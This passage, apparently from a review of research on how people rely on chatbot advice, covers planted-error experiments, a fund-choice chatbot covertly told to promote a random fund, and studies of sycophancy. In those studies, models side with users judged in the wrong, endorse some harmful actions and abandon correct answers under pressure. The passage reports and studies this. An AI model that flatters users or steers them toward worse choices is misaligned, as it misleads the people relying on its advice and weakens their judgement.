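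Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to invest per period, and then saw the two funds' charges. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. What the investor gets back is

final value = (payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth

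Growth depends only on the index, so it is the same for both funds and cannot change which one is better. Before growth, someone who pays in 45 units per period has (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 with fund A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 with fund B. At 100 units the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, so fund B is better. Fund A is better for payments below 66.7 units and fund B for payments above that, whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

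Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund, but a breakdown by the amount invested suggests that this figure overstates their skill. Of those who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 87.7% chose it, but so did 71.9% of those for whom fund A was better. As Greubel and colleagues suggest, most people apparently preferred the fund with the lower percentage fee, regardless of how much they had invested.

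Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini before choosing. The researchers instructed it to promote a randomly selected fund, and investors did not know about this instruction. Without that instruction, the model identified the better fund in 99% of 1,000 test cases.

When a chatbot promoted the better fund, 87.2% of investors chose correctly, an increase of about 24 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, 34.4% did, a fall of 29 points. Investors most often sent a single message before choosing.

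The effect of the advice differed by amount. Among investors for whom fund A was better, good advice from the chatbot raised correct choices from 28.1% to 74.4%. Among those for whom fund B was better, bad advice cut correct choices from 87.7% to 48.4%. Their habit had served them well, but it gave them little protection when a chatbot recommended the other fund. Financial knowledge helped a little. Among investors who received bad advice from a chatbot, each additional right answer on a four-question financial literacy test was associated with an increase of about 5 percentage points in correct choices.

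Based on the published fees and returns, choosing the worse fund cost less than 10 pence on average, whatever amount the investor had chosen. Some people may have followed the chatbot because working out the fees was not worth the trouble. With a pension, a few per cent is a lot of money, so people might check the advice more carefully or ask someone else.

### Telling investors about the bank's interest

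Greubel and colleagues tested whether people are more careful when they know that an adviser has something to gain. They presented the same chatbot to another group as a service from the investor's bank. A second participant played the bank and earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the chatbot promoted. Investors knew that the bank's bonus depended on their choice, but not how large it was or which fund would earn it.

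The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund. It also includes the results for human advisers.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professionals | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The disclosure made no detectable difference. When the advice was bad, it raised correct choices by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to +9, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is not.

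The disclosure was also rather vague. Investors learned that the bank had an interest in their choice but not which fund it favored, so they couldn't tell in which direction the advice might be slanted. The sensible response was to compare the fees on their own, which most people had trouble doing. A warning that the bank earns more from fund A might have worked better, although research on advertising gives some reason for doubt. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and explicitly labeling those products did not significantly reduce the effect.

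Greubel and colleagues propose a check that does not depend on the customer becoming suspicious. When two products offer the same benefits, a firm should not recommend one that never pays more than the other without documenting a reason specific to the client. A computer can easily make this comparison for two index funds. The check would not help with most of the advice people seek from chatbots, where the options differ in more than price.

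### Paid human advisers

In two further groups, the adviser was an ordinary participant who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose the fund randomly assigned to the adviser. Investors knew that the adviser's bonus depended on their choice, as they did with the bank's chatbot. These human advisers influenced investors toward both the better and the worse fund, but less than the chatbot did. The share of correct choices was 9.9 points higher with the bank's chatbot than with human advisers when the better fund was promoted, and 13.6 points lower when the worse one was.

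People who reported working as financial advisers came closer to matching the chatbots. When they promoted the worse fund, the chatbots' small lead in influence was not statistically significant. The advisers' group was small, with 200 investors in all, so it is uncertain whether professionals or chatbots are more influential. The experiment does establish that a chatbot can steer people at least about as well as a professional adviser, and it can do so for any number of customers at once.

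The researchers examined the transcripts to explain the gap in influence. The chatbot and human advisers made similar arguments, mostly about fees, and investors sent them similar numbers of messages. GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of each conversation on a nine-point scale, without being told whether the adviser was human. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7, and this difference accounted for much of the gap. A model may favour its own style of writing, but ratings by another company's model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results. Investors also knew whether their adviser was human, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the text.

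### Missing good advice and accepting bad advice

In terms of the two-by-two table of reliance, the Oxford participants often rejected right advice, while many of the investors accepted wrong advice. Both groups may have made these mistakes because they could not reliably tell which suggestion was right, rather than because the first trusted chatbots too little and the second too much.

In the Oxford study, the conditions that participants settled on were right hardly more often than the chatbots' suggestions in general. The investors did a little better, as they were somewhat harder to mislead than to help. Without advice, 36.3% would have chosen the worse fund, and good advice corrected about two-thirds of that group. Bad advice misled a little under half of the 63.7% who would otherwise have chosen well. Both fractions assume that the advice pushed nobody toward the other fund. Investors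 were slightly less satisfied with bad advice than with good, rating it 3.75 out of 5 on average compared with 4.08, but 3.75 is still too high to suggest that they had noticed what was wrong.

The form of the advice was probably a large part of why the same weakness led to rejection in one experiment and acceptance in the other. The medical chatbots typically mentioned two or three conditions, most of them wrong, and left the choice to the user. The investment chatbot was told how much the investor was putting in and consistently favoured one fund. People who cannot judge the advice may drop the right item from a list but accept a single recommendation. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but it fits Landes and colleagues' finding that people tended to accept moral advice unless it was obviously absurd. Someone who doesn't know the subject would find it reasonable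 to explain a headache as a migraine or to choose a fund for its low fee.

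## Planted errors, and the features of an answer that change who accepts them

In the fund experiment, the researchers chose which fund the chatbot promoted, so they could measure how many people the bad advice misled. Other researchers have planted errors in logic puzzles, trivia, car valuations and shopping plans. Several also varied the form of the answer, for example by adding an explanation or a list of sources, to see which features lead people to accept a wrong answer and which help them notice the error.

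### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

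In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory. A third had no help, and the others could consult GPT-4o on any puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short justification.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

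The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often make the planted mistakes on their own. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it averages over people who asked the chatbot and people who didn't.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises their argument as a claim that AI has become a third mode of thinking, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation. Seven puzzles are a narrow base for such a broad claim. The experiments also recorded only what people answered, not how they reached it, so a participant who read the justification carefully and found it plausible looks the same in the data as one who copied the answer unread. Shaw and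 Nave acknowledge that deferring can be sensible for someone who solves fewer than half of such puzzles alone.

In the second experiment, a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people worse at the puzzles but did not detectably change how selectively they followed the chatbot. Money and feedback made people more selective in the third experiment, where some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in a group without pay or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%.

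The table shows the share of puzzles that each group solved.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| With pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Pay and feedback improved the results in every column, including the one without a chatbot, so the improvement came partly from people getting better at the puzzles themselves. With access to a wrong answer, people who got pay and feedback still did about 19 points worse than they did alone, compared with about 12 points worse in the other group. These differences are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it makes sense that a wrong answer does more harm to people who could have solved the problem themselves.

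The same participants received both pay and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback seems more likely to have caused the extra rejections, because people who discover that they have just copied a wrong answer learn that the chatbot makes mistakes. In the quiz by Jones and colleagues, participants who learned the correct answers also came to rely much less on a chatbot that was always wrong. People who ask a chatbot about a headache or a landlord rarely get such prompt feedback.

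### Explanations

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and a careful reader might use those reasons to catch a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether people do this. They asked 308 American adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a preliminary test had answered it correctly.

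An invented chatbot called Theta answered half of each participant's questions correctly and half wrongly. Each reply was a single sentence, either alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants did not learn how often Theta was right. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
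|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. This is because the right answers to the chosen questions tended to sound less plausible than the wrong ones.

Adding an explanation to the bare answer raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by almost 5 when it was wrong. It also made people more confident in their answers and less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65% of those who saw a bare answer wrote a follow-up question they wanted to ask, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation.

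The explanations were a poor guide because ChatGPT wrote fluent ones for both the right and the wrong answers. The researchers told it which answer to defend and asked why that answer was correct. A reader who doesn't know the population of Brazil cannot easily tell which explanation to believe.

Some people also misunderstand what a chatbot's explanation is. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT, and many took its explanations as more or less faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. An explanation gives reasons the answer might be true, but the process that produced the answer may have been quite different, and users have no reliable way to check.

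### A higher score without better judgement

Explanations can still improve people's decisions if the chatbot is usually right, but an experiment with used cars shows why this improvement can be misleading. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each listing in advance, and the researchers selected listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts.

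Some participants saw only an overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, or an explanation, or all of these. The table compares the participants who saw only the overall verdict with those who saw everything.

| | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
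| Separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

The last column is the share of decisions with appropriate reliance, and it follows from the other two:

correct decisions = 0.75 × right advice accepted + 0.25 × wrong advice rejected

The extra information mostly made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted about 10 percentage points more of the right advice and 8 points more of the wrong advice. This made them look better at using the advice, because it was right three times out of four. Someone who accepted all of it without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, more than either group.

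Discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, needs a different measure, such as the gap between the share of right advice people accept and the share of wrong advice they accept. This gap was nearly the same with the overall verdict only (67.8 − 56.2 = 11.6 points) as with all the extra information (77.4 − 64.6 = 12.8 points). If only a quarter of the advice had been right and people had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the extra information would have lowered the share of advice they judged correctly from 49.8% to 45.9%.

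For cars on which the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them made practically no difference when they conflicted. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had set its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. The verdicts also all came from the same model, so they were not independent opinions.

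People might learn to treat conflicting verdicts as a warning in a system where such conflicts do predict errors. Mishra and colleagues did not tell their participants what a conflict meant or give them feedback from which they could learn it.

### Sources and contradictions

In the Theta experiment, adding three source links to a bare answer raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 points when Theta was wrong. Including an explanation as well as the links undid most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

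The best format for helping people reach the right answer depends on how accurate the chatbot is. With Theta, which was right half the time, people got 52.6% of questions right when they saw sources alone and 47.7% when they saw an explanation alone. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a more accurate chatbot, the two formats would work equally well when the chatbot was right about 75% of the time, and explanations would work better above that. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would get 72% of questions right with explanations and 69% with sources.

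Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and 45 clicked every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, those who had links but did not click got 24.2%, and those without links got 19.5%. Even those who clicked gave Theta's wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time. People who click may also be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

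These results also depend on good sources. The links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and made unsupported statements, and a case study in which ChatGPT invented medical references. They suggest that bad sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

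The study's own data give some reason to worry. When Theta was wrong, fewer participants accepted its answer if the reply had links, but participants' confidence in their own answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several wrote that sources made an answer more credible. An invented reference can reassure a user just as a real one can if she doesn't open it, and if she does, it gives her nothing with which to correct the mistake.

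Contradictions within an answer also helped some people reject wrong answers. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not.

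The researchers found these contradictions in ChatGPT's text rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Still, about seven in ten people accepted an answer they could have refuted with the numbers in front of them. The replies were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, so a contradiction in a longer, more technical answer would presumably be harder to notice.

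### Withholding an answer or expressing doubt

When a chatbot is likely to be wrong, it can also give no answer, which researchers call abstention. This keeps users from accepting a wrong answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether occasional abstention also changes how people treat the advice they do get.

In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other group was told that the system advised only when its input was likely to help, and saw "No advice available" on two of the decisions. On the last two decisions, the AI advised everyone the same way, and the researchers counted how often people switched to its recommendation.

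Among the participants who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance was 53.3% in the group that had seen the AI abstain and 38.2% in the group that had always received advice. Among the other participants, it was 68.1% and 73.4% respectively, a small difference in the opposite direction that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who have firm opinions, since they have to reconcile each recommendation with what they already think. The self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference.

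The experiment cannot show whether abstention helps people spot errors, because the advice always recommended a good option. The researchers also chose at random which decisions would come without advice, whereas a real system would abstain when it was unsure. If that system failed to abstain and gave a wrong answer, people who had become more receptive because of its earlier abstentions might be more likely to accept it.

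Instead of abstaining, a chatbot can answer and add that it is unsure. Wolczynski and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-person expressions of doubt reduced overreliance on answers to factual searches. Such wording helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is wrong. If a model hedged every answer, people would reject more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones, which is the opposite of the effect that extra information had in the car experiment.

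Some evidence suggests that expressing doubt helps users when it matches the model's own uncertainty. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which explanations that reflected the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right.

### Warnings, highlighting and length

The easiest warning for a company to add is a standing notice that its chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found the evidence that such notices work weak and mixed. In one experiment they reviewed, Kıyak and colleagues found that medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its diagnostic advice about as readily as students who did not. In another, Spearing and colleagues found that measures drawing attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements.

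More specific information appears to work better than a general notice. Cabrera and colleagues told users what kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong, and this helped them catch its errors in three different areas. Such a description tells users which answers need checking. Highlighting the parts of an answer in which the model has little confidence also shows users what to check. According to the review, such highlighting has changed people's behaviour, but companies are unlikely to offer it voluntarily.

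The review also includes an experiment by Bo and colleagues that used numerical estimates and problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Besides a disclaimer and highlighting, they tested advice that implied its answer without stating it, so users had to work the answer out. This makes it harder to copy an answer without reading the argument, but a user can follow a faulty argument to its conclusion just as well as a sound one. These methods all improve judgement only if people still accept right answers.

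Theta's explanations made its replies many times longer, so part of their effect may have come from length rather than content. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on human ratings has passed this preference on to chatbots. None of the planted-error experiments described here compared short and long versions of the same argument, so they cannot show how much length alone persuades people.

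### Questions before the answer

Follow-up questions from the chatbot might have brought out the symptoms that people in the Oxford trial failed to mention. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that such questions can also make people less careful with the answer that follows.

The study's 180 participants each did three everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock or finding a flat, and each task had three fixed requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences, then gave a reply that respected them. For the other half, it replied straight away. Each participant received one reply that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it herself, then recommend one that she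 could install but that would take two weeks to arrive.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more replies without changes, both correct (76% compared with 61%) and faulty (52% compared with 39%). They were also more satisfied, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

The increase in acceptance of correct replies may be partly justified. Without questions, the assistant had to guess people's preferences, so some people had good reason to ask for changes. But a better match to their preferences doesn't justify accepting a two-week delivery for something needed within one week. The gap in acceptance between correct and incorrect replies, which measures how well people told them apart, hardly changed. It was 22 points without the questions and 24 with them.

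People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the faulty replies when the error concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the assistant has understood them. In the lock example, the reply respected the user's wish to install the lock herself, which may have made that part of the plan seem settled.

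The planted errors were relatively easy to find, since participants could compare the reply with a short list of requirements on the same screen. In a preliminary test with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a factual error, which they could have found by opening the sources. Chatbots that ask more questions may still be better for users overall, because their answers will fit the situation more often. But tests that measure only satisfaction or acceptance would not reveal the drawback.

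### Features that persuade and features that help

The table shows the change in the share of answers people accepted, in percentage points, for each feature that was varied. The Theta and car experiments each varied two features. In the Theta experiment, the figures for explanations and sources compare each with an answer that had neither. In the car experiment, the figure for each feature is an average over the groups with and without the other feature.

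| What the researchers added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | +4.6 |
| Explanation (Mishra and colleagues) | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Separate verdicts (Mishra and colleagues) | +4.9 | +6.1 |
| Clarifying questions (Zheng and colleagues) | +15 | +13 |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | +4.6 | −22.3 |

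The directions of these changes are more informative than their sizes, which are not directly comparable because the tasks and the people differed. Some of the smaller changes may also be due to chance. Explanations, separate verdicts and clarifying questions mainly led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Only sources and the combination of pay and feedback reduced acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones.

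A link to population figures or a message that the last answer was wrong gives a person information from outside the chatbot's answer, but an explanation or a second verdict from the same model can repeat the original mistake. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their displays gave people more information about how the system had reached its advice but nothing new about the car. Readers can find contradictions without outside information. A contradiction shows that something in the answer must be wrong, though not always which part.

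### Confidence in oneself and in the machine

How people treat an answer also depends on how sure they are of themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 American adults planned four events, including a dinner party and a camping trip. Before each one, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then request advice, which GPT-4 had written beforehand and the researchers had edited to remove one important step.

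Participants asked for advice on 81% of the events. They asked more often when they had less confidence in themselves or more confidence in the AI, and both kinds of confidence also predicted how closely their plans resembled the advice. Many plans copied the advice heavily. Of the plans written after participants asked for advice, 53% scored above 0.8 for textual similarity to it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

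The advice made plans fuller but may have narrowed people's attention. Plans by people who had requested advice covered 55% of the steps in a model plan, compared with 27% for people who had not. Yet only 15% of those plans included the step the researchers had removed from the advice, compared with 30% of the plans made without it. People chose whether to ask, so weaker planners may have asked more often, which could explain some of the difference. A missing step is also easier to overlook than a false statement, because the reader has no text to question.

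In the puzzle experiments, too, participants who trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers. They also consulted it more often. In the first experiment, participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, but in the second, test scores did not predict whether people followed the chatbot.

Self-confidence protects people from bad advice only by making them less willing to take any advice, including good advice. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who received advice on every decision were about half as likely as other participants to accept the final recommendations, all of which were good. Some had already chosen another good option and lost nothing by keeping it. But even when their first choice was poor, they accepted only 41.4% of the advice they received in the later part of the experiment. How people responded to abstention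 depended on how expert they thought they were, not on how many good choices they had made without advice.

Using a chatbot can also change these beliefs. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 participants would receive advice, and those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves. In the first puzzle experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People with access to it rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it. They solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, compared with 46% for people working alone.

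## Why advice that agrees with the user is accepted

The chatbots in the planted-error experiments gave their wrong answers regardless of what the user thought. But people who describe their own quarrel or plan usually reveal which reply they hope for, and a model can adjust its answer to match. In the British trial, people whose chatbot had flattered them were more likely to report following its advice, but the researchers had not deliberately varied flattery. Later experiments varied both agreement and praise.

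### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave three sets of messages to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. One set contained 3,027 general requests for personal advice. Another contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The third set contained 6,560 messages describing potentially harmful actions, including deceptive and illegal ones such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

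Another model then picked out the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action. The table shows the share of these that approved.

| Messages | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 87% | 39% |
| Posts by people who had lost the vote | 51% | 0% |
| Potentially harmful actions | 47% | no figure |

The paper reports that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be the average of three percentage-point differences (48, 51 and 47) rather than a relative increase.

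One user had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted human reply explained that such parks expect visitors to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate, according to The Decoder. In a radio report published by WYSU (2026), Cheng described a user who had kept someone waiting on a video call for half an hour for the fun of seeing them suffer. The models' answers differed on whether this was acceptable.

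The percentages leave out the many replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position in about 1,430 of its 6,560 replies about harmful actions, so only about a tenth of the 6,560 explicitly approved of the action. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their findings held when they also counted implicit approval, such as helping with a plan without questioning it.

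### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom readers of the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had set up one version of the chatbot to approve about as often as leading commercial models do and another to disapprove.

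The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with approval than with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
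| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, taking steps to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

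Approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why people accepted them. People may also have mistaken approval for an impartial verdict. Participants often described the approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

Suppose a woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong in a quarrel. A discerning adviser sides with 90% of people who were right and only 20% of people who were wrong. If this adviser sides with her, the chance that she was right rises from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If a chatbot that sides with 90% of people who were right and 80% of people who were wrong does the same, the chance rises only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or 53%. If she mistakes the chatbot for a discerning adviser, she will be much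 too sure that she was right.

The experiments compared approval only with disapproval and had no group that received no advice, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval making people surer and how much from disapproval making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took these as approval. No one knew who had been right in the participants' own conflicts, either. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot would have misled them.

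### Whether Reddit is a fair comparison

The human answers to the general requests came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Critics object that Reddit is unusually argumentative, so even a reasonable adviser would look sycophantic by comparison. The 0% in the table also results from how the researchers chose the posts. If they had asked individual people about each post, some would have sided with its writer.

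*Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of another Reddit forum, r/relationship_advice, gives some support to this objection. The forum's voting system rewards people who sound certain and tell others what to do. In a check of 50 pairs of replies, the human reply was more certain than the model's in 72% and more in favour of leaving in 76%. According to the study, comparing models with such a forum shows how far they are from one extreme, not from typical human advice. Differing from Reddit is also not necessarily a fault, since experts in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) ranked models' advice above top-voted Reddit advice, both overall and for effectiveness.

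Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, but report that their results held when they used the judgements of online crowdworkers instead. A critic named Meng pointed out in a letter to *Science*, quoted by the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), that humans are likely to be sycophantic too. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on whether people treat the AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant, and that no single human baseline is perfect.

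*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models with themselves instead of with Reddit's verdicts. Each model judged an action or opinion independently and also replied to a user who had described it. The replies were more agreeable or more non-committal than the independent judgements.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4 mini 1,591 conflicts, told once from each side. Without special instructions, the model told both parties they were not at fault in 24.6% of the conflicts. Sometimes neither party is at fault, so not all of these verdicts were mistakes. But when the researchers instructed the model to put agreement first, it cleared both parties in 62.7% of the same conflicts.

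Models may therefore differ less from ordinary human advisers than the comparison with Reddit suggests, but Reddit's bluntness probably does not explain all of the measured difference.

### How people rate accurate and agreeable assistants

Naveed and Fain also tested whether people prefer an agreeable assistant in everyday tasks. They gave the same model four system prompts. The "objective" version put accuracy first, stayed respectful, and changed its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The baseline version had no special instructions. The mildly sycophantic version was supportive and criticised only gently, and the strongly sycophantic version agreed even at the expense of accuracy.

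All four versions did about equally well on a general-knowledge test when nobody argued with them. On another test, where a user repeatedly pressed for a different answer, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%.

In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline, so people seemed to dislike getting less agreement than usual but not to want more.

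Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, and this rate hardly varied between versions. Their confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. The drop in confidence may have been useful, since the questions were contested, but the evidence that the four versions differed in their effect on confidence is uncertain.

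In the other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback. Those given the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those given the baseline. A model graded the final emails without knowing which feedback each writer had received, and their quality did not differ between groups. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, so better criticism may have been unable to improve them much.

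The ratings came from discussions of opinions and the accuracy scores came from separate tests, so these results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may have been less warm as well as less agreeable, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separated considerate wording from agreement. They had models rewrite replies that told Reddit users they were in the wrong, so that each reply acknowledged the user's point of view but kept the verdict. On a seven-point scale, 200 participants rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals. For replies originally written by models, the gain was only 0.13 points, presumably because most were already polite. Participants also thought users would be more likely to listen to the considerate versions.

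Common measures of sycophancy can score this kind of tact as deference. When Isley and colleagues rewrote a larger set of human replies in the same way, 97.9% kept their verdict, but the set scored as much more sycophantic. The problem affects measures that count validating or indirect language. It affects Cheng and colleagues' main figures less, because those record whether a reply approved of what the user had done.

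### Agreeing with the conclusion or with the reasons

A reply can also agree with a user's reasons but not with her conclusion. Suppose a mother who cares most about her family is considering a promotion that would leave her less time with her children. One adviser tells her to turn it down because being present is how she cares for them. A second gives the same advice, but because turning it down keeps her free for a bigger offer later. A third tells her to take it because the money will help her care for them in the long run.

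In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people from the US and the UK a choice of three advisers in eight everyday dilemmas. They used a questionnaire about each person's values to determine which decision and reasons should suit them. In 40% of their choices about whom to ask for advice, participants picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked it about 8 percentage points more often than the adviser that matched both, and 10 points more often than the one that matched only the decision.

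People seeking advice may want to hear another option from someone who cares about the same things. If so, users may welcome a chatbot that doesn't endorse their plan. But the questionnaire only predicted which decision a person would favour. A participant who valued family most could still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser she chose agreed with her. Park and colleagues also measured which adviser people chose, not whether they followed its advice.

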